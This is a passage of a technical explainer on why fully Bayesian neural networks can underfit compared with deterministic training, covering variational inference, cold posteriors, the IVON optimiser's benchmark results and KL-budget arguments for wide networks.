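# Why Bayesian neural networks with priors over all weights can underfit compared with deterministic training

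## Bayesian neural networks and what underfitting means

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The weights are the adjustable numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs, and an image classifier can have millions of them. To make a prediction, the user draws many sets of weights from the distribution, runs the network once with each set and averages the outputs. The averaged prediction spreads out where the sampled networks disagree. The main attraction of the method is that this spread gives an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.

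In practice, Bayesian neural networks with priors over all weights have often fitted their data worse than the same networks do after ordinary training. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* that they "often underfit" and listed several possible causes: the prior, the approximate posterior, unstable training, and the extra variance from sampling weights. Distinguishing these causes requires some definitions. Ordinary training is the easiest place to start because it already includes a prior.

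### Weight decay and the peak of the posterior

Deterministic training finds one value for each weight by minimising a loss. Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$, and write $p(y\mid x,w)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the target $y$. The usual loss is

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w) + \frac{c}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

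The first part is the average negative log-likelihood, which is small when the network gives high probability to the correct targets. It is the cross-entropy for a classifier and, up to constants, the squared error for regression with Gaussian noise. The second part is weight decay, a penalty of strength $c$ on large weights.

The same formula has a Bayesian reading. A prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the training data $D$ under the weights $w$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

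$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},$$

where $p(D)$, the evidence, does not depend on $w$. Suppose now that each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The logarithm of the posterior is then the log-likelihood minus $\lVert w\rVert^2/(2s^2)$, plus a constant, and this equals $-nL(w)$, again up to a constant, when $s^2 = 1/(nc)$. So deterministic training with weight decay looks for the peak of a posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, set out. With 50,000 examples and $c = 0.0005$, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2.

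Practice departs slightly from this correspondence. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) says that the best weight decay tends to be lower than the MAP interpretation suggests. He calls this "common knowledge" but knows of no good reference for it. If he is right, many deterministic baselines already give the prior less influence than the Bayesian networks they are compared with do.

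A MAP estimate is still a single set of weights. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, insist for this reason that it is not Bayesian as such. A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,w^{(k)}),$$

with $S$ sets of weights drawn from the posterior. A fully Bayesian (or fully stochastic) network does this for every weight. A partially stochastic network has some random weights and a single fitted value for each of the others.

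### The ELBO and its two terms

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network of useful size, because the evidence is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Variational inference puts a simpler distribution $q(w)$ in its place, the variational posterior, and fits the parameters of $q$ by optimisation. The criterion is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions that is zero only when they coincide. Substituting Bayes' rule into the divergence between $q$ and the exact posterior gives

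$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p(w\mid D)) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p(w)) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)] + \log p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$. Minimising the left-hand side is therefore the same as maximising

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p(w)).$$

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. It can never exceed $\log p(D)$ because a divergence cannot be negative. Both main explanations for underfitting start from the ELBO. The expected log-likelihood measures how well the network fits the data on average over weights drawn from $q$, so noise in the weights lowers it. The KL term grows as $q$ moves away from the prior.

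The most common choice of $q$ is mean-field, which treats the weights as independent Gaussians, each with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This doubles the number of parameters to fit, and $q$ cannot represent correlations between weights. If the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference, the exact posterior is a long diagonal ridge, and a mean-field $q$ can keep the variance of the sum small only by giving both weights a small $\sigma$.

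For one such weight, with a prior of mean zero and variance $s^2$, the KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right],$$

and the term for the whole network is the sum over weights. The part in $\mu$ is weight decay again, $\mu^2/(2s^2)$, exactly as in the MAP estimate. The rest is new. It is zero when $\sigma = s$ and climbs without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, so precision has a cost even for a weight whose mean stays at zero.

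Narrowing one weight's distribution to a tenth of the prior's standard deviation adds only about 1.8 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) to that penalty. Narrowing a million weights this way adds 1.8 million nats, whereas the log-likelihood of a ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly on 50,000 training images is only about 115,000 nats below that of a perfect one. A distribution that leaves most weights wide can therefore have a higher ELBO even though it fits the data far worse.

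### One training step

The expected log-likelihood has no closed form, so training estimates it by sampling. The difficulty is to differentiate through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick gets round this by drawing noise that has no parameters and then shifting and scaling it. In the version by Blundell and colleagues, which they call Bayes by Backprop, a step runs as follows:

1. Draw one standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for each weight.
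2. Set $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\sigma = \log(1+e^{\rho})$ so that $\sigma$ stays positive whatever the value of $\rho$.
3. Run the network with these weights on a small batch of data, and add the batch's share of the KL term to the loss.
4. Backpropagate. The data's contribution to the gradient for $\mu$ is the ordinary gradient at the sampled weights; for $\sigma$ it is the same gradient times $\varepsilon$.
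5. Update $\mu$ and $\rho$.

Apart from the scaling and shifting, this is ordinary backpropagation with weights that are randomly sampled at each step. The amount of noise in each weight depends on the data. If the total training loss is roughly quadratic along one weight, with curvature $h$, the noise variance that maximizes the ELBO is $\sigma^2 = 1/(h + 1/s^2)$. A weight that the data hardly constrain has $h$ near zero, so it keeps nearly the full prior variance $s^2$.

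In step 3, with $M$ batches per pass through the data, each batch should carry $1/M$ of the KL term, or the batches can carry unequal shares that add up to one. Blundell and colleagues found it useful to give the first batch about half of the total, the next a quarter, and so on. Unequal shares change when the KL term is applied during a pass, but not its total weight.

### Two other approximations

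Markov chain sampling runs a random walk through weight space whose long-run distribution is the posterior, and keeps some of the weight settings it visits as samples. It doesn't require a simple $q$ and becomes exact as the chain grows longer, but exploring a large network's posterior adequately can take too much computation to be practical.

The Laplace approximation first finds the MAP estimate and then centres a Gaussian on it, with a spread given by the curvature of the log posterior at that point. It can therefore be run after ordinary training, but it describes the posterior only near one peak.

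### Tempered and cold posteriors

Much of the evidence on underfitting comes from experiments that sharpen the posterior artificially, with a number $T$ called the temperature. Two versions exist:

$$p_{\text{tempered}}(w) \propto p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w), \qquad p_{\text{cold}}(w) \propto p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ both are the ordinary posterior. At $T = 0.1$ both count every training example ten times, and the cold version also raises the prior to the tenth power. In variational training, tempering means multiplying the KL term by $T$. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, popularized the term "cold posterior" by reporting that test predictions were best at some $T$ below 1, a result known as the cold posterior effect. Arbel and colleagues use "tempered" for what most others call cold, and $\lambda$ means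 $T$ in Aitchison's paper but $1/T$ in Zhang (2024), *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

With Gaussian priors the two versions differ only in the prior's variance, as Aitchison points out. Raising the prior density of one weight to the power $1/T$ gives

$$\left[\exp\left(-\frac{w^2}{2s^2}\right)\right]^{1/T} = \exp\left(-\frac{w^2}{2\,T s^2}\right),$$

which is, up to normalisation, a Gaussian of variance $Ts^2$. A cold posterior at temperature $T$ with prior variance $s^2$ is therefore the same distribution as a tempered posterior at the same $T$ with prior variance $Ts^2$.

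It would be a mistake to conclude that the choice makes no difference, because experimenters usually hold $s^2$ fixed while they vary $T$. Writing out what each version subtracts from the expected log-likelihood for one mean-field weight, without constants, makes the contrast plain:

$$\text{tempered: } \; T\,\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2s^2} - T\log\sigma, \qquad \text{cold: } \; \frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2s^2} - T\log\sigma .$$

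Cooling and tempering both weaken the term $-T\log\sigma$, which favours wide distributions, but only tempering also weakens the prior's pull on the mean towards zero. As $T$ goes to zero, the cold version tends to the MAP estimate with its weight decay intact, while the tempered version tends to maximum likelihood, with no weight decay. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows that in linear regression a cold posterior has the same mean as the ordinary one and a covariance multiplied by $T$. Cooling such a model can therefore improve it only by reducing the spread, whereas tempering a network could help by reducing noise, weakening the prior, or both.

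### Three findings under one name

Authors use "underfitting" to mean a worse fit to the training data, underconfident predictions, or worse accuracy on test data. These often occur together but can occur separately.

In the plain sense, underfitting means that the network predicts even the training data worse than the same architecture can when trained deterministically. Training accuracy and training negative log-likelihood measure this. With random weights, the negative log-likelihood can be computed in two ways. The first averages the losses of the individual weight draws, and Zhang calls the result the Gibbs loss. The second averages the predictions before taking the loss, and he calls the result the Bayes loss. The Gibbs loss, which appears in the ELBO, is never smaller than the Bayes loss, so comparing it with a deterministic network's loss will make the Bayesian network look worse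 than its averaged predictions are.

Some loss of training fit is normal even with exact inference. If the posterior is Gaussian and the log-likelihood is quadratic around its peak, random draws lower the training log-likelihood by half a nat on average for each direction in weight space that the data determine well. Zhang's definition allows for this loss by counting a posterior as underfitting only if some other posterior has both a lower training Gibbs loss and a lower test Bayes loss. Zhang also proves that lowering the temperature of a tempered posterior always reduces the training Gibbs loss, at a rate proportional to the variance of the log-likelihood across draws. The ordinary posterior therefore underfits by this definition whenever a slightly lower temperature improves test predictions. The lower training loss alone is not evidence of underfitting, because cooling produces it in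 any case.

A model is underconfident when its predictions are too spread out, even if their mean or top choice is right. For example, a classifier might pick the correct class for every training image but give it a probability of only one half. Its accuracy is 100%, but its negative log-likelihood is 0.69 per image, compared with 0.01 for a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 99%. The expected calibration error can reveal this problem, which accuracy misses. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. An absolute gap doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so one must also check that confidence is below accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins.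 They describe the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label) as proper scoring rules, which reward both calibration and sharpness.

Underfitting is easier to examine in regression, where the mean and the spread of a prediction are separate numbers. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks on points from a sine curve with IVON, a mean-field training method. Both had two layers, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. The mean prediction followed the data reasonably well in both, but the larger network had much wider intervals where the data lay. Both networks would therefore do reasonably well on squared error, but the larger one would do worse on negative log-likelihood because its intervals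 are too wide. This is one toy problem, and the authors call the work preliminary. Some writers would call the larger network underfitted. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025), for example, applies the word to a variational posterior whose variance returns to the prior's when parameters greatly outnumber data.

A drop in test accuracy is the weakest evidence of the three, since overfitting produces it too. Only the training figures can tell which has happened. Nor does a distribution over weights always cost accuracy. Abdennadher and Garner (2026), in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, applied IVON to spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, and tested them on spoken digits. Accuracy rose from 98.10% with deterministic training to 99.51%, and the test negative log-likelihood fell from 0.0553 to 0.0233, while the calibration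 error stayed about as low as before. (The two runs also differed in batch size and dropout, so the gain may not all be due to the random weights.)

### Where the fault may lie

According to Wenzel and colleagues, a Bayesian network can predict badly only because of its inference, its prior or its likelihood. In variational training, the inference can fail in two ways. The optimiser may not reach the best available $q$, perhaps because sampled weights make its gradients too noisy. Or it may reach the best $q$, but no mean-field distribution resembles the posterior well enough. If neither is the cause, the exact posterior itself predicts poorly because of the prior or the likelihood.

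No single experiment separates these causes. The best mean-field posterior for a linear model can be written down, so linear models show what the approximating distribution does when optimisation is perfect. Theorems about the maximum of the ELBO in wide networks do much the same. Measurements of gradient noise provide evidence about the optimiser. Long Markov chains don't use $q$, so they test the prior and likelihood, to the extent that the chains have converged. Changing the prior or making most weights deterministic shows what helps, but either change can affect more than one cause. For any report of underfitting, the most important questions are therefore whether the poor fit would remain if the optimiser were perfect and whether it would remain if the posterior were exact.

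## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

In 2020 a fully Bayesian network lost clearly to its deterministic counterpart on two standard image benchmarks. Dusenberry and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, a convolutional image classifier with 36.5 million parameters. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The Bayesian version had Gaussian priors and mean-field Gaussian posteriors over the full set of weights. These are the test results, averaged over ten runs:

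| Data | Training | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deterministic | 96.0% | 0.159 | 0.023 | 36.5M |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully Bayesian | 94.7% | 0.214 | 0.029 | 73M |
| CIFAR-100 | Deterministic | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.085 | 36.5M |
| CIFAR-100 | Fully Bayesian | 77.3% | 1.030 | 0.111 | 73M |

The Bayesian network made about a third more errors on CIFAR-10 and an eighth more on CIFAR-100. Its calibration was also worse. On artificially corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images its accuracy was 71.3%, against 76.1% for the deterministic network. A fully Bayesian recurrent network that predicted deaths from hospital records also did worse than a deterministic one, with a test negative log-likelihood of 0.221 against 0.213. (Earlier work had tuned the size of each recurrent network separately, so this pair may differ in more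 than the random weights.)

The image result came "despite an extensive search over hyperparameters". Dusenberry and colleagues suspected weight variance, which makes optimisation difficult, and "overregularization due to priors over all weights", but tested neither directly. They called the result underfitting based on test figures alone, although only training figures could confirm it.

### How IVON sets the noise in each weight

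More recent results are much better for Bayesian networks. The most important come from *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), the optimiser used in the sine-curve and spoken-digit experiments described earlier. IVON fits the same kind of mean-field Gaussian as the 2020 baseline but finds the variances in a different way.

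IVON minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[\bar\ell(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per training example and $\lambda$ is the effective sample size. When $\lambda$ equals the number of examples $n$, this is the negative of the ELBO. The user does not choose the prior variance directly but sets a weight decay $c$, which implies a prior variance of $s^2 = 1/(\lambda c)$. Each weight has a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss. One training step goes as follows:

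1. Draw $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ for every weight, and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a small batch at these perturbed weights.
2. Form a rough curvature estimate, $\hat h = g\,(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$.
3. Blend it into the running estimate, with $\beta$ very close to 1:
$$h \leftarrow \beta h + (1-\beta)\hat h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)^2\frac{(h-\hat h)^2}{h+c}.$$
4. Move the mean by $-\alpha(\bar g + c\mu)/(h+c)$, where $\bar g$ is a running average of the gradients and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
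5. Set $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+c)}$.

Step 2 estimates curvature from an ordinary gradient. If the loss is quadratic along one weight, the gradient at $w$ is $g_0 + h(w-\mu)$, where $g_0$ is the gradient at the mean. Multiplying this gradient by $(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$ and averaging over many draws of $w$ gives $h$, because the term with $g_0$ averages to zero.

A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative, which would cause problems in steps 4 and 5. The last term in step 3 prevents these problems. With $x = (1-\beta)(\hat h - h)/(h+c)$, the update multiplies $h+c$ by $1 + x + x^2/2$. This factor equals $\tfrac{1}{2}[1+(1+x)^2]$, so it is never below one half, and the quantity under the square root stays positive.

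Step 5 uses the previous section's formula for the best noise variance, $1/(\text{curvature} + 1/s^2)$, with $\lambda h$ as the curvature of the total loss. Bayes by Backprop instead updates each $\sigma$ using its own noisy gradient. IVON uses one curvature estimate to set both the noise and the step size for $\mu$, so a weight in a flat direction gets wide noise and long steps. IVON needs only one gradient per step. Training a GPT-2 language model with 355 million parameters took 44.7 hours with IVON and 37.5 hours with AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models.

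### Results against AdamW and SGD

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They compared IVON with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is usually the stronger baseline for this kind of network:

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
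|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average over 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The model in the third row was trained with random weights but predicts with a single set of weights. It has most of the accuracy gain over SGD, so averaging mainly improved calibration. Shen and colleagues think the noise steers training towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. If so, weight noise can be a useful regulariser, provided there isn't too much of it.

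Language models are usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. When GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on about 49 billion tokens, IVON reached lower validation perplexity than AdamW at all three sizes: 17.9 versus 18.1 at 125 million parameters, 14.1 versus 14.5 at 355 million, and 12.6 versus 13.0 at 773 million. IVON's training loss was also equal to or lower than AdamW's. That training loss is the best evidence here against underfitting in the plain sense of fitting the training data poorly, since most of these comparisons leave out results on the training data.

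Fine-tuning gave smaller differences. On eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, a DeBERTaV3 model with 440 million parameters averaged 91.1 with IVON and 90.7 with AdamW. The smaller RoBERTa averaged 86.0 with IVON and 85.9 with AdamW. Both comparisons used only IVON's mean weights for prediction, so they show that training with random weights did not lower the average scores, but they do not test Bayesian averaging.

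IVON did slightly worse than SGD with a small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reaching 50.9% against 51.1%. Averaging over draws also raised this network's calibration error from 0.020 to 0.060. The increase is consistent with the noise making the network underconfident, but calibration error doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. On film reviews, a recurrent network trained with IVON scored 89.6% with its mean weights and 87.7% when averaged over 64 draws, while SGD scored 85.1%.

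### Whether these runs were untempered

Shen and colleagues kept the KL term at full strength for ImageNet by setting $\lambda$ to 1,281,167, the number of training images, so $T = 1$. This matters because a good result obtained by scaling the term down would be weak evidence about the ordinary posterior. Their ImageNet weight decay of 0.00005 gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.125, which is in the normal range for a deterministic baseline. They also used $\lambda = n$ for CIFAR and TinyImageNet.

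The value of $\lambda$ is less clear for the language models. The default is again $\lambda = n$, but Shen and colleagues list no value for GPT-2, and for text $n$ could count documents, sequences or tokens. They found that a larger $\lambda$ could improve performance and stabilise training when fine-tuning on very small datasets. Since the prior variance is $1/(\lambda c)$, raising $\lambda$ at a fixed weight decay both strengthens the likelihood and narrows the prior, which gives a cold posterior with $T = n/\lambda$.

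The initial variance needs more attention than the temperature. IVON starts with $h$ at a constant $h_0$, and on ImageNet this was 0.05, a thousand times the weight decay. Each weight's starting variance was therefore about a thousandth of the prior's, with a standard deviation of 0.004. GPT-2 training began at the same ratio. Shen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $h_0$. The starting standard deviations below follow from their settings for this network:

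| $h_0$ | Starting $\sigma$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.062 | 82.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% |

SGD reached 91.9% on the same task. In the first row, the network's predictions are no better than chance, and its negative log-likelihood of 2.303 matches that of uniform predictions over ten classes. This happens even though the noise starts at less than half the prior's standard deviation of 0.316.

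All five rows have the same prior, $\lambda$ and approximating family, so they share one ELBO and one best $q$. Their results might differ because a good $q$ exists but wide initial noise obscures the gradients that would lead to it. Alternatively, the best $q$ might itself be wide and fit poorly, and a narrow start keeps IVON away from it throughout the run.

The second explanation remains possible because $h$ changes so slowly under the published settings. The CIFAR runs lasted 200,000 steps with $\beta = 1 - 10^{-5}$, which leaves about 14% of $h_0$ in the running estimate at the end. If the data do not constrain a weight at all, its curvature estimates average zero, and the ELBO is highest when the weight has the full prior variance. With $h_0 = 0.5$, the weight would instead finish with about 1/340 of the prior variance. The same calculation gives about 1/370 for GPT-2. IVON can thus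 optimise an untempered objective and still stop well before the variances reach their best values. Comparing the final ELBO across the five rows would help to test this explanation, but the published results include only test metrics.

Variational training commonly starts with narrow distributions. Dusenberry and colleagues recommended this for their own method, which makes only a small set of multipliers random, because it improved accuracy. They also suggested that distributions that start narrow may be less likely to widen later, leaving poor estimates of uncertainty.

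The optimiser itself seems to matter. Shen and colleagues also ran Bayes by Backprop on the same ResNet-20, with the same initial posterior and no cooling, and it reached 91.1% accuracy, against 92.7% for IVON. The negative log-likelihood for Bayes by Backprop was almost the same as for SGD (0.289 and 0.288), so even the older method was not far behind ordinary training on this small network. An ensemble based on an earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that ranked methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a near-exact posterior. This makes it less likely that IVON's narrow distributions are badly wrong, but the ranking shows only that the other entries were further off, and an ensemble is more flexible than a single mean-field Gaussian.

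### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Later work has extended these methods to models with billions of parameters by making only a small fraction of them random. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a language model efficiently by freezing each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adding a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 48,000 numbers to train instead of nine million. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, used IVON to fit a distribution over the entries of $A$ and $B$ only. The resulting network is partially stochastic, and nearly all of its weights keep their pretrained values.

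Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, on six sets of commonsense questions gave an average accuracy of 79.5% with AdamW, 80.8% with IVON's mean weights and 80.7% with an average over ten draws. The calibration error fell from 0.187 with AdamW to 0.101 with the ten draws, and the negative log-likelihood fell from 1.74 to 0.65. IVON was less accurate than AdamW on one of the six sets, BoolQ, with 85.8% against 86.6%.

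BLoB, a rival method that applies Bayes by Backprop to one of the two adapter matrices, scored 80.1% with its mean weights but 78.4% with ten draws of the weights. It slightly outperformed AdamW with the mean weights, but the noise from sampling at prediction time was enough to make it score lower than AdamW.

These results do not show that an ordinary posterior works at this scale. Cong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 500,000 for the smaller datasets and to a million for the larger ones, although training ran for only 5,000 steps of eight examples each. Even if all 40,000 examples were different, the temperatures would be at most 0.08 and 0.04, respectively. By default, they also zeroed the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance after training, which improved calibration and removed some of the noise. The baseline was also badly overconfident, with 80% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood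 of 1.74, so some extra spread was bound to help.

Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the ELBO altogether. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density with respect to the weights. It doesn't involve the evidence $p(D)$, so one can compute the posterior's score even when the posterior itself is out of reach. Kim's method draws weights from the current $q_t$ and looks for a new $q$ that minimises

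$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q_t}\left[\alpha_t\lVert\nabla\log q(w)-\nabla\log q_t(w)\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla\log q(w)-\nabla\log p(w\mid D)\rVert^2\right].$$

The first part limits how far $q$ moves at each iteration, and the second moves it towards the posterior. The draws come from the old distribution, so the method does not have to differentiate through the sampling step.

Kim applied it to a ResNet-101 with 43 million parameters and a vision transformer with 305 million (a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Both were pretrained, and every weight had a Gaussian prior centred on its pretrained value. The table gives test error in per cent on four image collections, for ordinary training, for maximising the ELBO by the reparameterisation trick and for score matching:

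| Network | Data | Ordinary | ELBO | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Pets | 9.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Flowers | 15.0 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-101 | Aircraft | 48.0 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Textures | 38.2 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Vision transformer | Pets | 8.1 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Vision transformer | Flowers | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| Vision transformer | Aircraft | 54.3 | 53.0 | 52.3 |
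| Vision transformer | Textures | 34.1 | 32.8 | 32.5 |

Score matching has a lower error than ordinary training in all eight rows, but the plain ELBO also does in seven of them, so the new objective can't be the main reason the gap is absent. Kim reports better calibration for score matching than for the ELBO, but gives no calibration figures for ordinary training.

A likelier reason is the combination of the prior and the temperature. A prior centred on good pretrained weights pulls the network towards a solution that already works, rather than towards zero as the usual prior does. Kim defines the likelihood as $\exp(-\text{loss}/\tau)$ with $\tau = 10^{-6}$. If the loss is a sum over the training set, this is a tempered posterior with $T = \tau = 10^{-6}$. If it is an average, then $T = n\tau$, or 0.002 for 2,000 training images. In either case the KL term has almost no weight, so the experiment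 cannot show how the ordinary posterior would perform.

### Other differences between the arms

Because Bayesian and deterministic runs usually differ in several ways, including temperature and tuning, a benchmark comparison alone cannot show what caused a gap or what closed it. In the GLUE comparison, DeBERTaV3's developers had published AdamW scores averaging 91.4, higher than the average Shen and colleagues obtained with either IVON or AdamW. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce the published scores and lacked the resources for the full hyperparameter search, so IVON's advantage there may only reflect a weak baseline.

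Baselines for image classifiers vary as well. Dusenberry and colleagues' deterministic network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.159 on CIFAR-10, but they cite another deterministic baseline, from other researchers, that reached 0.129. That difference is more than half the gap between their own Bayesian and deterministic networks. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues note that a different setting of AdamW's damping constant might have brought its results closer to SGD's. They also replaced the ResNet-50's standard batch normalisation because it works poorly with IVON, so their SGD baseline differs slightly from the network most people would train.

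Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, complicates the comparison because it can affect Bayesian and deterministic networks differently even when both use it. A deterministic network trains on the altered images. The ELBO used to train a Bayesian network sums the log-likelihood over $n$ examples, and it isn't obvious whether $n$ should count the original images or the altered copies. Counting the copies would give the data more influence relative to the prior, as a lower temperature does.

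The result also depends on how many sets of weights the user draws for each prediction. The experiments above used 64 draws for IVON on images, ten for the Llama models and five for Kim's calibration and likelihood figures. Dusenberry and colleagues cite results from Heek and Kalchbrenner, who sampled the weights of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a Markov chain method. Their accuracy was 74.2% and their negative log-likelihood 1.08 with one draw, compared with 77.5% and 0.883 with thirty. The deterministic ResNet-50 of Dusenberry and colleagues scored 76.1% and 0.943, so the Bayesian method did worse than deterministic training with one draw and better with thirty.

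## Theorems on wide networks: when the prior outweighs the data

A better fit can raise a classifier's log-likelihood only up to a fixed limit, whereas the KL term is a sum over all the weights and can grow with the size of the network. In a large enough network, the distribution with the highest ELBO may therefore stay close to the prior and fit the data poorly. This is prior dominance, and a perfect optimiser would not prevent it.

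### A budget for the KL term

On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a perfect fit raises the log-likelihood by only the 115,000 nats mentioned earlier (50,000 ln 10) over guessing. Suppose some distribution over the weights gives chance-level predictions and has almost no KL term. Any distribution with a higher ELBO must then have a KL term below 115,000 nats, however well it fits.

The table below divides this budget evenly among the weights of three networks from the previous section. The last column shows how far each weight's standard deviation could shrink if its mean stayed at zero.

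| Network and data | Budget in nats | Weights | Nats per weight | Narrowest $\sigma$, relative to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 115,000 | 0.27M | 0.43 | 44% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-10 | 115,000 | 36.5M | 0.003 | 94% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8.9 million | 26M | 0.34 | 49% |

The Wide ResNet performed worse than its deterministic counterpart in 2020. If the budget were spread evenly across its weights, each weight's posterior could be only about 6% narrower than its prior, and any shift in the posterior's mean would use up part of that budget.

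The CIFAR-10 budget could also be spread unevenly. It would allow the distributions of about 64,000 weights to narrow to a tenth of the prior's width while the rest stay unchanged. That is nearly a quarter of the weights in the ResNet-20 but only 0.2% of those in the Wide ResNet. Such a network could still fit well if the remaining weights did no harm, for example because they belong to hidden units that training has switched off (overpruning).

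The calculation also assumes that a network can do as well as guessing with only a small KL divergence from the prior. Weights drawn from the prior can make confident wrong predictions, which are worse than guessing, but shrinking the final layer's weights usually prevents this. A ResNet-20 has 640 weights in that layer, and narrowing each one's distribution to a hundredth of the prior's width adds only about 2,600 nats to the divergence.

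Deterministic training doesn't penalize precision in the weights. It can set a weight that the network doesn't need to exactly zero, where it has no penalty and adds no noise. In a mean-field network, the posterior over the same weight must either stay wide, which adds noise, or become narrow, which increases the KL term.

The budget also helps to explain the IVON results on CIFAR-10. In the most accurate ResNet-20 run, a weight that the data do not constrain would finish with about 1/340 of the prior's variance, by the estimate in the previous section. This adds 2.4 nats. If the other weights are at least as narrow, the KL term is 650,000 nats or more, over five times the budget. A network that guesses would then have a higher ELBO than this one, which reached 92.7% test accuracy. The run probably did well because it stopped far from the best $q$. (Shen and colleagues do not publish the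 final variances, so this is a rough estimate.)

### Why the mean prediction returns to zero

The budget is an upper limit and does not reveal what the best $q$ looks like. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, answered this for regression with one hidden layer. With $M$ hidden units, the network is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u_j\,\varphi(v_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

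where $\varphi$ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. For simplicity, let every weight and bias have a standard normal prior. The factor $1/\sqrt M$ keeps the variance of the prior's predictions the same at every width. Giving the output weights $u_j$ a prior variance of $1/M$ would have the same effect.

Coker and colleagues proved that, as $M$ grows, the mean prediction of the best mean-field posterior tends to zero at every input, whatever the training data. (They centre the targets, so zero is also the average target.) The proof has three steps:

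1. Evaluate the ELBO at the prior itself. The KL term is zero there, and the mean and variance of the predictions do not depend on $M$. The ELBO is therefore the same at every width.
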